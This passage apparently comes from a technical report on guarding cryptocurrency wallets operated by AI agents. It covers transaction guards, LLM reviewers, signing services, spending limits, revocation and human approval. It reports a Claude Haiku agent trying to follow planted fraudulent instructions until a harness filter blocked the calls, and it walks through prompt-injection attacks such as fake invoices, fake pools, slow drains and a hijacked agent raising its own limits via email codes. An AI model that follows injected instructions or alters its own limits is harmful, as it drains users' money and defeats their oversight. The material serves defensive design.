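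Ten of the reverted transactions were payments in a token whose owner raised the transfer fee from zero to between 30% and 90% after the check. The user's balance would have fallen by the expected amount, but the payee would have received only 10–70% of it. A check on the payee's balance stopped these payments. An independent audit found that Ghosh's first draft lacked this check and counted the amount the agent meant to pay instead of the amount that arrived. When Ghosh removed the payee-balance check for comparison, the share of attacks prevented fell to 86.4%.

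All nine attacks that succeeded against the full method were slow drains, in which a misled agent made 20 to 30 swaps in a pool that paid 98.5% of a fair price. Each swap lost about 1.8%, within the 3% limit. The session budget limited the attacker's gain to between $4,530 and $4,760 per attack, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without a guard. These nine attacks account for the entire $42,000 in the table.

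The list stopped every slow drain because the attacker's pool wasn't on it. It failed only on 40 drift attacks, all of which the full method stopped. Using both would therefore have prevented all 140 harmful scenarios, though the list would still have blocked honest pools it didn't include. This is a good reason to add result limits to an address policy like the one in the previous section, rather than replace the policy with them. However, if an attacker could drain money through a permitted pool, only the session budget would limit the loss.

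### Using a language model as the reviewer

Another option is to have a second language model review each transaction. Ghosh gave Claude Opus 5.5 the user's task and the decoded calls for 120 of the scenarios, half of them harmful, and asked it to allow or deny each transaction. In a second version, the model also saw the simulated result. The model prevented 58.3% of the attacks in both versions, while Proof-Gated Signing prevented 93.3% on the same scenarios.

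Without the simulation, the reviewer refused all five swaps that were about to be sandwiched, because they were large and had a minimum output of zero. It also refused five similar swaps that nobody attacked, which was reasonable. The guard can't identify this kind of risk from a clean simulation, but the conditions it adds still protect the swap.

The reviewer allowed all five deposits to a fake bridge, whose calls looked the same as those for a genuine one. When shown the simulation, the reviewer caught all five fake pools instead of one. But it also approved the upgradeable pool in all five cases, up from two, because the simulation had run before the attacker replaced the code. Five cases of each type are too few for reliable rates, but they show how accurate information about an earlier state can mislead a reviewer.

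*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) also compared language-model reviewers with a solver, on a task involving several financial transfers. The reviewers gave inconsistent results and missed some unsafe sequences. Some attacks used misleading text to change the authorisation rules and so got past the reviewers. As in Ghosh's tests, the solver-based guard was the paper's own design, and the experiment was meant as a proof of concept rather than a test of everything a deployed system would face.

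Ghosh also ran 20 episodes in which Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model operated a wallet themselves. Each model attempted the same ten tasks, six of them with a planted instruction. Both models ignored a fake invoice and a fake pool. Opus declined a fraudulent token giveaway and a request to transfer ownership of the vault. Haiku reported trying to follow both, but a safety filter in the software running it blocked the calls before they reached the guard.

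The fake bridge deposit mentioned earlier was the only attack that both models proposed to the guard, which rejected it. Haiku also proposed two malformed transactions that would have failed anyway. The models had information that they were using a test blockchain, which may have made them more cautious. Each model attempted each task only once.

### Gas costs and refused transactions

The checks added a median of about 41,100 gas, a 46% increase for the test's small batches. With ether at $3,000, that costs about 12 cents at a gas price of 1 gwei and $6 at 50 gwei. The percentage would be lower for larger DeFi transactions, because the added gas stays roughly the same. The guard took a median of 0.16 seconds to decide.

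False refusals may be a bigger problem. The three ordinary tasks that failed in the main test were swaps of about $100,000 to $117,000. They would have lost 2.2–2.6%, but the guard refused them because the loss could have exceeded 3% if prices were slightly off.

Long sessions created more problems because the budget counts ordinary trading costs as losses. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 harmless transactions each, and 183 of the 200 passed. The budget blocked nine transactions in three of the sessions, after 23 to 31 transactions. Another four were blocked because they were large trades that exceeded the 3% limit, and the remaining four would have failed even without the guard. When the simulated pools' prices moved away from the guard's fixed prices, only 155 passed.

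Ghosh suggests making the budget grow with trading volume. That volume should be the amount the user expected when setting the budget, because an attacker who controls the agent could otherwise raise the limit by making extra trades. The guard also needs current prices from a source the attacker can't influence.

An attacker can also exploit the conditions by changing the price just enough to make the agent's transactions fail. Each failure costs the user only gas, but if the agent is trying to reduce a debt before Aave lets outsiders take the collateral, repeated failures could cost far more than a slightly worse price. Such a task may need wider limits than a routine swap.

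### What the guarantee omits

The mathematical proof covers only transactions that execute through the guarded path, and only the assets that the guard tracks. It assumes that these assets' true prices are within 0.5% of the guard's prices and that their token contracts report balances correctly. If the user sets a 30% loss limit by mistake, the guard will enforce that limit. An agent that holds the key and can call the account directly can bypass the guard.

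The proof does not cover permits, nor does it cover collectibles and other positions without a readable balance. For the Aave and vault task, the guard would need prices for both the Aave deposit receipts and the vault shares. Without these prices, it would block every deposit because tokens without a known price would enter the account.

The value policy also blocks genuine bridge deposits, because the money leaves and nothing comes back in the same transaction. To allow them, the user would have to authorise a list of specific bridges in advance, and the protection would then depend on that list.

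Ghosh did not measure how often real transactions drift between a check and execution, or replay past thefts on a copy of the real blockchain. So the 50 drift cases show that the problem can occur and that the conditions can stop it, but they don't show how much a typical DeFi agent would save.

### Other ways to enforce a result

Some wallets already enforce the result of a simulation. MetaMask's *What are transaction simulations?* describes "Added protection", which simulates a transaction before the user signs it and makes the real one revert if the outcome doesn't match. It is on by default when a smart account in the browser extension interacts with an untrusted contract, and it costs extra gas. MetaMask designed it to protect against malicious contracts that detect a simulation and behave harmlessly until the real transaction. Phantom, a Solana wallet, adds similar checks called Guard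 Instructions, according to Berger's *Phantom enhances anti-spoofing transaction security using Lighthouse Protocol*.

These features ensure that the user gets what the preview showed. That helps if a person has read and approved the preview, but an agent acting alone may propose a terrible trade and get exactly that result. Proof-Gated Signing also checks whether the expected loss is acceptable. Its 3% limit would have blocked the $50.4 million swap, even though the user received slightly more than quoted.

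Ethereum developers have also proposed adding outcome checks to the network itself. *EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025), a draft standard, would let a contract inspect all the balances, stored data and code that a transaction changed, along with the events it recorded, and reverse the transaction's actions if something is wrong. The user would still pay for the gas. This inspection could reveal changes that a list of tracked balances misses, but it depends on another proposal, EIP-8141, for a new type of transaction.

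A forum proposal, *EIP-draft*, would instead have the user sign a declaration of the events that a transaction may record. Events are easier to describe than raw storage changes. For example, a rule could forbid any event that shows a transfer out of the user's account. But Forshtat and colleagues warn that a contract can move value without recording an event, or record an event for something that didn't happen, so balances are stronger evidence.

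Forshtat and colleagues also warn against basing the limit on information that the transaction can change. If a check uses a price source to calculate how much the user should receive, the transaction may have just manipulated that source. They recommend fixing the minimum amounts and permitted spenders when the user signs. Even then, no check on one transaction can stop a spender from using an old allowance in a different transaction, or confirm that a bridge later delivers the money on another chain.

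## Who holds the key and where the limits are enforced

Proof-Gated Signing protects the user only if the agent can't sign without the guard. Simpler limits also work only if every transaction has to pass through the place that enforces them. A user who wants an agent to spend at most 1,000 USDC a day could set that limit in any of four places.

| Where the limit is | What it can take into account | Whom the user has to trust | What defeats it |
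|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | Everything the model reads, including the reason for a payment | The model, and everyone whose text it reads | A successful prompt injection or an ordinary mistake |
| The agent's software | The user's request, each tool call, and data from any chain | The developer, the host, and the author of every plugin | A stolen key, a malicious plugin, or control of the computer |
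| A signing service | Every request for a signature, on any chain | The service, and anyone who can change its rules | A breach of the service or theft of an administrator's credentials |
| The smart account | The call, and the state of its own chain | The contract's developers, and whoever has the owner's key | A flaw in the code or theft of the owner's key |

### Why a limit in the prompt is not a permission limit

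An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never spend more than 1,000 USDC a day", affects what the model is likely to propose, but the account doesn't enforce it. If the model still proposes a transfer of 30,000 USDC, nothing compares that amount with 1,000, and the account accepts the agent's signature. The worst-case loss is therefore the same with or without the instruction. A permission limit, by contrast, determines what the account will accept.

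A spending limit written in the prompt can also fail without an attack. The model has to keep its own running total, and if earlier payments have dropped out of its context, it may start again from zero.

Instructions are still useful for preferences that no contract can check, such as "avoid vaults whose returns you can't explain".

### Limits in the agent's software

Ordinary code around the model can keep an exact total of spending and compare a payment's recipient with the one the user named. A wallet that receives only the finished transaction can't make that comparison.

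But this code protects the money only if the key can't be used without it. The Owockibot leak showed that a thief with a copy of the key doesn't need to run the agent's software. An agent that can run commands on its own computer may also be able to edit the file that sets its limit.

Keeping the key off the computer that runs the agent helps protect it from theft. In the server mode of MetaMask's agent wallet, the keys are in secure hardware elsewhere, and the local software stores only wallet details and login data. File permissions normally protect the login data from other users of the computer, but not from an agent running under the same user account. An attacker who controls the agent might therefore take over the session, but could not copy the key.

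### How autonomous existing DeFi agents are

Outsiders often cannot tell where an agent's limits are, or whether software is making the decisions. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) selected ten investment agents for closer study from more than 1,900 crypto projects labelled as AI. Only three of the ten actively traded pooled funds. Two used passive strategies, such as allocating deposits to vaults, and five gave advice or simulated trades.

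The researchers chose the ten for size and variety, so the sample doesn't show what share of all agents trade. The two passive agents most resemble the USDC example. One of them, Giza, reported 30,000 agents managing about $6.9 million, an average of roughly $230 each.

Four of the ten projects had public blockchain addresses, but Yu and colleagues couldn't confirm that the agents acted without human input, because the blockchain doesn't show whether software or a person initiated a transaction. ElizaOS agents can trade only if the developer adds an optional plugin, and a deployed agent's plugin settings aren't public. The team behind Virtuals Protocol, where over 17,000 agents had launched, told the researchers that most were basic connections to other services and few could carry out advanced trades.

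Yu and Sui work at Pantera Capital, which invests in crypto companies, and Zhao works at Ava Labs, which develops the Avalanche blockchain. Their employers could benefit from a growing market for agents, so there is reason to be cautious about their view that the poor results reflect an immature market rather than a flawed model. But the results hardly promote agents, since holders of 11 agent projects' tokens had lost a combined $191.7 million. Wallet permissions can't prevent such losses, because people bought the tokens themselves. The survey covers agents up to November 2025, and today's may be more autonomous.

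### Keys that the agent never holds

A signing service keeps the account's private key and gives the agent a separate credential for requesting signatures. Turnkey, a company that provides wallets to developers, describes four steps:

1. The user creates a limited user for the agent, which has no permissions at first, and writes rules for what it may sign.
2. The agent sends a transaction to Turnkey, using its own API key to identify itself.
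3. Turnkey checks the transaction against the rules inside a secure enclave, an isolated computing environment.
4. The enclave signs the transaction if the rules allow it.

A thief who steals the API key can request only the signatures that the rules allow. The user can also replace the API key without moving the money to a new account.

Secure hardware reduces the number of people who can copy the private key. Coinbase's *Security* explains that the company's enclaves have no permanent storage or outside network connection, and that even an administrator can't log in to them. Privy, another wallet provider, uses the same type of enclave. However, an enclave can't detect a valid request sent by the wrong person. Coinbase authenticates requests to its server wallets with a secret that the developer holds, so the developer has to protect that secret even though the key never leaves the enclave.

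Threshold signing splits the key into shares and requires a set number of them to sign. With a 2-of-2 split, a thief who has one share can't sign. The split is less useful if the same company runs both computers that hold the shares. Circle runs both for its user-controlled wallets, and its Circle Agent Wallets build on the same system. Circle says it can't move funds without the user's authorisation, but the user has to trust it to keep the shares apart and to check logins correctly. With Circle's developer-controlled wallets, the developer can run one of the two computers, in which case signing needs both the developer and Circle.

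Neither method protects against a stolen login. Coinbase's *Wallet Types*, which describes an older product with a 2-of-2 key split, warned developers that splitting the key did not protect their API keys or account credentials.

A smart account can separate the user's role from the agent's without a signing service. TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* describes one such design for a blockchain outside the Ethereum family. The agent creates its own key pair and keeps the private key. The user then deploys a contract that stores the user's address as owner and the agent's public key as operator. The contracts are an unaudited developer preview.

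| Design | Where the account's key is | What the agent uses | Who can change the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase server wallet | Coinbase's enclave | The developer's credentials | Anyone with an API key that may modify policies |
| Circle Agent Wallet | Two shares, both on Circle's servers | A login session | Anyone who can use the session and read the confirmation email |
| Privy wallet owned by the user | Rebuilt in Privy's enclave when needed | A limited signing credential | The user |
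| Turnkey wallet | Turnkey's enclave | Its own API key | Root users, and others whose rules allow it |
| Smart account with a session key | With the user | The session key | Whoever has the owner's key |

### What a signing service can check

A signing service receives permits and other off-chain messages as well as transactions, so it can refuse to sign messages that a transaction filter would miss. Privy's rules can check individual fields in these messages. If a wallet has a policy, Privy denies any type of request that the policy has no rule for.

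Coinbase, by contrast, accepts a request by default if no rule covers its type. Its rules can cover transactions, plain messages and structured messages such as permits, so a developer who restricts only transactions could leave an agent free to sign a permit for the user's entire USDC balance. Coinbase's project-wide rules also take precedence over those for a single account. If the project accepts any payment up to 1 ETH, an account rule that blocks a particular address won't stop a payment of 0.5 ETH to that address.

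A service can also add up spending across several chains. Circle's global limit covers USDC and EURC, its euro token, on every Ethereum-compatible network it supports. The full amount of a token approval counts toward the limit when the agent submits it. Without a custom limit, an agent can move up to 100 USDC a month.

Circle's other rules are less precise. Its list of permitted contracts doesn't restrict which functions an agent can call on them, and its recipient rules cover transfers and the spenders in USDC and EURC approvals. As documented, neither checks the recipient named in a withdrawal from Aave. The user would need another control to stop an agent from sending the money to someone else. Circle also can't stop a protocol from using an allowance that already exists.

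Privy can limit total spending over a rolling 24 hours, but it updates the total only after it signs. Suppose the limit is 1,000 USDC a day and an attacker sends 20 requests for 1,000 USDC at once. All 20 could pass before Privy records any of them, for a total of 20,000 USDC. With a cap of 100 USDC per transaction, 20 simultaneous requests could take at most 2,000 USDC. Privy describes its rolling limits as disaster prevention, not strict real-time enforcement.

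If a developer groups the totals by recipient, they don't cap overall spending. One of Privy's examples allows 1,000 units of a dollar token per recipient per day, so an attacker with ten addresses could take 10,000 a day. A rule that relies on a running total also can't approve an ERC-4337 operation containing several calls, which makes it harder to combine Privy's spending totals with the batch that approves, uses and resets an allowance.

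### Combining a signing service with a smart account

Anyone can read a smart account's rules and confirm that they are in force, and the agent's session key can't bypass them. But the account on one chain can't read spending on another, and bugs in its code can make the rules fail.

A signing service can keep a total across all chains, but its rules are usually visible only to its customers, who must trust the service to apply them. Enclaves can provide cryptographic evidence of which code they are running, which reduces this need for trust. However, Privy enforces some rules outside its enclave, including limits on transfer size that require a simulation.

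A breach of the service could endanger every customer's account, while a misled agent normally endangers only one user's. In an article about Coinbase's system, AWS says that an outside company with full control could deny service, and that customers could lose funds if someone compromises the company.

Using both reduces the damage if either one fails. Suppose a user has 30,000 USDC on each of three chains and wants to let the agent pay anyone, up to a total of 1,000 USDC a day across all three. The table shows how much an attacker could take in one day.

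| Where the limit is enforced | Attacker misleads the agent | Attacker controls the agent's computer | Attacker controls the signing service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's instructions | 90,000 | 90,000 | No service |
| Agent's software | 1,000 | 90,000 | No service |
| Signing service | 1,000 | 1,000 | 90,000 |
| Smart account on each chain | 3,000 | 3,000 | No service |
| Smart account on each chain, with the session keys in a signing service | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

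In the rows without a service, the agent's computer holds the signing key. For the smart accounts, this is only a session key. The figures assume that the rules have no mistakes, the service counts simultaneous requests correctly, and the attacker can't change any limits.

The limits in the last row also depend on keeping the smart accounts' owner keys away from the service. For example, if Coinbase uses EIP-7702 to add spending permissions to an ordinary account, the owner key is the account's original private key, which those permissions don't restrict.

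Combining the two means the user has to maintain two sets of rules, and a legitimate transaction fails if either is out of date. If the service goes offline, the agent can't withdraw from a failing protocol, although the user still can with the owner key. Using both is probably worthwhile for a 50,000 USDC deposit but excessive for a budget of 100 USDC a month.

### ERC-8196

ERC-8196 is a proposed standard for wallets that execute an AI agent's action only with cryptographic proof that it complies with the owner's policy. According to the text published by Ethereum, the standard relies on ERC-8004 to register agents and ERC-8126 to give them risk scores.

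The policy names the agent and the owner, and lists the permitted actions and contracts. It also sets a maximum value per transaction, start and expiry dates, a risk limit and, optionally, a daily cap. To act, the agent signs a message containing the proposed call and a hash of the policy. The wallet checks the agent's registration, risk score and policy before making the call, then records the action in a log. Each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, so later tampering is detectable.

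The function that executes an action accepts a signature but has no input for a separate proof of compliance, so the "proof" is weaker than its name suggests. The signature shows that the agent linked the action to a particular policy, but the wallet's own code still has to check that the action obeys it.

That check would be too weak for most of the tasks considered so far. The value limits are in wei, the smallest unit of ether, and a call that transfers 50,000 USDC normally sends no ether. A wallet that checked only the ether sent against the limit would allow it. The policy has no field for a token amount or for a recipient inside the calldata. It also names actions with words such as "swap" without defining which contract functions they cover. Developers could add stricter checks, but two wallets that both followed the standard could then enforce different limits for the same policy.

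The risk limit is also easy to misread because its field is called minVerificationScore but sets a maximum. Lower scores mean lower risk, and the wallet must reject an agent whose score is above the limit. With a limit of 20, it accepts a score of 15 and rejects 60.

Even a correct score describes the agent's past, including links to sanctioned addresses, so it can't show whether a web page has just misled the agent. The wallet must check the score before every action, so a sudden increase could also block an emergency withdrawal. ERC-8196 does have one clear advantage over ERC-7715, which is that it requires every policy to have an expiry date.

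### Who can change the limits

Suppose an agent may spend 100 USDC a day but can also change that limit. An attacker who controls the agent can raise the limit to 30,000 USDC and then take that amount. The worst-case loss is the most an attacker could take through any sequence of permitted actions, including changes to the limit.

Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of privilege matters most here. One key should let the agent spend within the limits, and changing the limits should require a second key that the agent can't use. An attacker would then have to defeat two independent protections to take more than the limits allow.

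In Privy, a wallet's owner can change its policies, add signers and export the private key, while a signer can only request signatures. For trading while the user is offline, Privy generally recommends making the user the owner and the application's server a restricted signer. But Privy's *Agentic wallets* guide mainly explains another arrangement, in which the application's own key owns the wallet. An attacker who obtained that key could send payments and rewrite the policy. Privy suggests requiring several keys for important changes, which helps only if one breach can't expose enough keys to approve a change.

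Turnkey's root users can bypass every rule if enough of them agree, and Turnkey warns developers never to make an agent a root user. However, one of its setup methods temporarily adds the agent to the root group, and the agent could keep that power if the next step fails. Turnkey also lets users change their own credentials unless a rule forbids it, so a thief with the agent's API key might add a second key and keep access after the user replaces the first.

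Email confirmation can fail in a similar way. Circle sends a code to the email address used for the agent's session before it accepts a new policy. This protects the user if no one else can read the inbox. But if the agent manages the user's email, an attacker who controls the agent can request a higher limit, read the code and confirm the change. A copy of Coinbase's skill file for its Agentic Wallet instructs agents with email access to log in by themselves. Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* describes a spending cap for each session, so if a new login also resets the cap, an attacker could keep logging in to spend more. The codes should go to an inbox that the agent can't open.

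Strict control over changes can also leave the user unable to make any. Turnkey gives the example of five root users, any two of whom can act together. An attacker needs to compromise two of them to steal the funds, but if four lose access, nobody can correct a mistaken rule. For low-value accounts, Turnkey suggests letting either the user or the business act alone as root. The business can then help a user who is locked out, but an attacker who takes over its root credentials can bypass every limit on the account.

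An agent can safely be allowed to reduce its own authority. Turnkey recommends letting it delete its own Turnkey user account, so that someone can quickly cut off a compromised agent. An attacker could use this permission to interrupt the agent's work, but not to take the user's money.

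## Expiry, revocation and approval by a person

When a user deletes an agent's credential at a signing service, the service stops signing for that agent. Delegations the user has already signed stay valid, and so do token approvals. The user has to revoke each of these separately, which usually takes a transaction.

### Six ways to end authority

| Method | Who can trigger it | Cost | When it takes effect |
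|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry time | Nobody has to, because the user sets it in the grant | Nothing | In the first block after the deadline |
| Call limit | The agent, by using its last call | Nothing extra | When the last call executes |
| Cancelling one delegation | The account that created it | One transaction | When that transaction executes |
| Raising the nonce | The account that created the delegations | One transaction for any number of delegations | When that transaction executes |
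| Removing a session key | Whoever has the owner's key | One transaction | When that transaction executes |
| Revoke request to the wallet | The user or a connected application | Depends on the wallet | When the wallet's own cancellation executes, if it sends one |

An expiry time is the most dependable of the three controls because it works even if the user is asleep or has lost their key. If the agent works on several chains, the expiry should be a clock time, not a block number. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) lets a trading agent act for 216,000 blocks, which is 30 days with 12-second blocks. On Base, where a block takes about two seconds, the same number of blocks would last only five days.

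To cancel a delegation, the user's account has to disable it through the Delegation Manager, after which any attempt to redeem it reverts, according to MetaMask's *Disable a delegation*. Deleting the agent's copy isn't enough, because a delegation is a signed message and other copies may exist. Disabling it writes one new entry to the blockchain, so it should cost about as much as a first token approval (14 cents in the earlier example, at a gas price of 1 gwei), plus the overhead of a smart account.

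According to MetaMask, only the account that created a delegation can disable or re-enable it. But if the account has disabled one agent's delegation, a second agent with an unrestricted grant from the same account could make the account re-enable it.

The nonce method avoids this problem. A delegation can include a caveat with the current value of a counter called the nonce. When the user raises the counter, every delegation with the old value stops working, and nobody can lower the counter again. Delegations without the caveat are unaffected.

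MetaMask's *Understanding advanced permissions* tells users to revoke permissions under "Dapp connections" in the wallet's menu. An application can also send the wallet a revoke request under ERC-7715. The standard specifies how the wallet should reply but does not require it to cancel the permission on the blockchain. If a wallet only removed the permission from its own list, the agent could still redeem it.

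### When a transaction overtakes its revocation

Suppose a user sends a cancellation through the public queue of pending transactions. An attacker who controls the agent sees it and submits a redemption with a higher fee, which executes first. Both transactions succeed, so the wallet correctly shows the permission as revoked even though the attacker has already taken the money.

Sending the cancellation privately hides it from most attackers. A spending limit also helps, because it still applies during the race.

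Ramil and colleagues propose a delay for large transactions. In their example, an agent may trade up to $50,000, but any trade above $10,000 must wait 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes. The owner sends a revocation five blocks after the agent submits a $50,000 trade. The revocation becomes final 20 blocks later, so the trade fails when the 64-block wait ends.

If the owner sends a revocation 50 blocks after the trade, it would become final at block 70, which could be too late. To be sure of stopping the trade, the owner has to revoke within about nine minutes. The paper's proof wrongly treats any revocation sent before the delay ends as in time. Its estimate of 20 blocks to finality is also too low for Ethereum, which normally takes about 13 minutes or more to finalise a block. A wallet that waits for finality there would need a longer delay.

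### What survives cancellation

Stopping an agent doesn't stop everything it has started. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe how a job already in another system's queue can still run after a controller cancels the task, revokes the agent's access token and detects that its program has exited. In three of their simulated runs, cancelling the task or withdrawing authority at its source did not stop a scheduled action. The action failed only when the system that would carry it out also rejected it.

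Cancelling a delegation on the blockchain is more reliable than stopping the agent, because the Delegation Manager can reject requests that use a cancelled delegation. But the manager doesn't control everything the agent leaves behind.

| What survives | Why | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Token approvals | The token contract doesn't check the delegation | Set each allowance to zero |
| An unused ERC-2612 permit | Anyone can submit it before its deadline | Use up its serial number with a permit for zero |
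| An unused Permit2 message | Anyone who has it may be able to use it before its deadline | Revoke the token's approval to Permit2 |
| Tokens in the agent's own account | They no longer belong to the user's account | Send them back with the agent's key |
| Tokens crossing a bridge | The bridge has already taken them | Secure the account where they will arrive |
| An open loan | The user's account owes the debt | Repay it |
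| A pending redemption | It may execute before the cancellation | Send the cancellation privately with a high fee |

If a session key signed a permit for a smart account, removing the key should also invalidate the permit, because the account checks the signature when someone submits the permit. A permit signed with the owner's key remains valid after the session key is removed.

### Shutting down an agent on two chains

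Suppose an agent works for a user on Ethereum and Base. On Ethereum, the user has deposited 10 ETH, worth $30,000, in Aave and owes 18,000 USDC against it. The user's account there also holds 6,000 USDC for repayments. On Base, the user's account holds 8,000 USDC and has given Permit2 an unlimited approval. The agent has 500 USDC in its own account on Base, and 2,000 USDC is crossing a bridge to the user's account there. The user then notices a trade they can't explain.

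Each ERC-7715 permission covers one chain, so cancelling the agent's grant on Ethereum doesn't affect Base. A sensible order is:

1. Suspend the agent's credential at the signing service, if it uses one. This stops new signatures on both chains without a transaction, but not transactions the agent has already signed.
2. Cancel the delegations and remove the session keys on both chains. The user should send the second transaction without waiting for the first to finish.
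3. Set the token approvals to zero, including the approval to Permit2. This comes after step 2 because an agent that can still call approve could create new approvals. A smart account can do both steps in one batch on each chain.
4. Send the 500 USDC back from the agent's account. If an attacker has copied that account's key, the money may already be gone.
5. Repay the loan or arrange for someone to watch it.
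6. Simulate an old redemption on each chain to confirm that it fails, and check that the 2,000 USDC has arrived.

If the danger is a hacked protocol and not the agent, the user should reset that protocol's approval first. If the user doesn't know which approval is dangerous, moving the 8,000 USDC to a new account protects it from all the approvals on the old account. The user still needs to clear those approvals before the 2,000 USDC arrives.

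The user needs a way to pay for gas on both chains. An account with 8,000 USDC but no ether on Base might be unable to cancel anything there.

Someone who upgraded their account with EIP-7702 can also use the original private key to remove the attached code. This disables every delegation and session key on that chain that depends on the code. Token approvals remain in effect, and any delegation that hasn't expired could work again if the user later reattaches the same code.

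### Redelegations after the parent grant ends

If the agent has passed some of its authority to a trading agent, cancelling the user's original delegation stops both, because the manager rejects a chain of delegations if any of them is disabled. The cancellation takes effect once its transaction executes, and only on that blockchain, although HackQuest's *Redelegator Finance*, a page about a project that uses such a chain of delegations, calls it a one-click kill switch that works instantly.

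The user can't cancel the trading agent's grant alone, because the first agent created it. If the first agent is compromised, the user has to cancel the whole chain. Any separate delegation from the user to the trading agent would still work.

Capability tokens used outside a blockchain can be slower to revoke. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes a method that can revoke any branch of a delegation tree, with a delay that depends on the tree's depth.

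### Losing authority while a loan is open

A user can lose money when an agent's authority expires or is revoked. Suppose Aave lets outsiders liquidate the loan in the example once the debt exceeds 80% of the collateral's value, which happens if ether falls below $2,250. The agent's task is to repay 6,000 USDC if the price falls to $2,500, which would lower the liquidation price to $1,500.

If the agent's permission expires on Friday and ether falls to $2,200 on Saturday, the agent can't make the repayment. An outsider could then repay 9,000 USDC, half the debt, and take $9,450 worth of ether, including a 5% bonus. The user would lose $450 even though nobody attacked the agent.

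Extending the agent's full authority would prevent this but also give an attacker more time. It is better to let the authority to borrow and trade expire first and keep a separate permission that can only repay the loan.

MetaMask's caveats for contracts, functions and calldata can create this permission. One delegation lets the agent approve USDC for Aave's pool, and another lets it call repay with USDC as the asset and the user as the borrower. An attacker could spend the reserve on repaying the user's debt at an inconvenient time, but they couldn't send it elsewhere.

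This permission should belong to a different key from the main agent's, so it still works if the main agent is compromised. It also shouldn't include the nonce caveat, because raising the nonce in an emergency would cancel it. The permission works only while the account has USDC. If the reserve runs out, the agent would have to withdraw and sell collateral, which brings back the risk of a bad trade.

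A permission that only allows funds to be returned to the owner is useful for vault deposits but can be dangerous for collateral. With ether at $3,000, the 18,000 USDC loan needs $22,500 of collateral to avoid liquidation. An attacker could withdraw the other $7,500 to the user's own account and leave the loan at the edge of liquidation. The agent should therefore repay the debt before it returns collateral.

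### A permission that only revokes approvals

Revoke.cash uses MetaMask's revoke-only permission to cancel dangerous token approvals while users are offline. In *How Auto-Revoking Works Under the Hood*, Kalis (2026) explains that the permission lasts ten years and that the user grants it to an account whose key stays offline. That account delegates to two server wallets, one for urgent revocations and one for routine ones, so a stuck routine transaction can't delay an urgent one.

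If someone steals a server wallet's key, the company can disable that wallet's delegation and appoint a new wallet without asking users for permission again. A ten-year duration is reasonable for a permission that can only cancel approvals, but it would be reckless for one that allows spending.

The service may still act too late. It has to identify an exploit first, and Kalis acknowledges that an attacker may be faster. It also spends at most $2 on each revocation, and the post mentions no exception for urgent ones. With ether at $3,000, resetting an allowance would exceed that cap at a gas price of about 28 gwei, or lower once the cost of checking the delegations is included.

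### Asking a person to approve large or unfamiliar transactions

A smart account can let an agent spend up to 1,000 USDC a day without approval and require the user's signature to spend more or to pay a new recipient. The threshold has to apply to the day's total, not to each payment.

The account should enforce this rule itself. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six agent frameworks. In all five that had an approval step before execution, another action could go ahead while the user was still deciding.

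The user also needs to know that the approved transaction is the one that will execute. After approval, the wallet could sign a delegation that fixes every call exactly, works once and expires in ten minutes. An attacker who then takes over the agent could execute only what the user approved.

Even an exact description of a transaction may not be enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may lie outside the action. For example, a withdrawal of 2.5 ETH to the user's own account looks harmless unless the prompt also shows the 18,000 USDC loan.

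### Evidence on habitual approval

The best data on approval fatigue come from coding agents, not wallets. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a controlled study, the company replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

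An automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting that reviewer. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people with their own money at stake might be more careful. Still, the decline during a session is a good reason not to ask users to approve every swap.

Fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds who supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group had to approve each action, another relied on an automatic reviewer, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

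Setting rules in advance reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people who did so blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked about every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. People had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. For a DeFi agent, prohibiting actions the task doesn't need is therefore safer than prompting the user to approve them.

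Poor information can also encourage people to stop reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, actions went ahead under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

Approving a whole plan may work better than approving each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this as one way to reduce interruptions, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may reject plans for being unhelpful rather than unsafe, but the difference suggests that they read the plans. A DeFi user could approve "move 10,000 USDC from Aave to this vault" once instead of three separate calls.

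*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests stronger confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. Nearly every blockchain transfer is irreversible, so a wallet should base its confirmation requirements on where the money goes, with stricter confirmation for a payment to a stranger than for a vault withdrawal to the user's own account.

### Delays and automatic pauses

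A delayed transaction goes ahead unless someone cancels it, while one that requires approval fails unless someone agrees. A one-hour delay gives no protection if the user is asleep, so a very large payment to a new address should also require approval. Neither delays nor approval requirements suit an urgent loan repayment, and a delayed swap may execute at a much worse price.

An account or signing service can also pause an agent after unusual activity, such as several refused transactions in a row. Claude Code similarly returns to manual approval after its reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. In Ramil and colleagues' example, the warning sign is a rise in the agent's response time from 200 to 280 milliseconds. A replaced model might cause that rise, but so could a slow network, and a misled agent might respond at its usual speed.

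An attacker could trigger a pause to stop an agent from protecting a loan. The pause should therefore block new borrowing, trades and outside payments but leave the repay-only permission active. A monitoring service can have permission to pause the agent but not to spend funds, while restarting the agent should require the user's own key.
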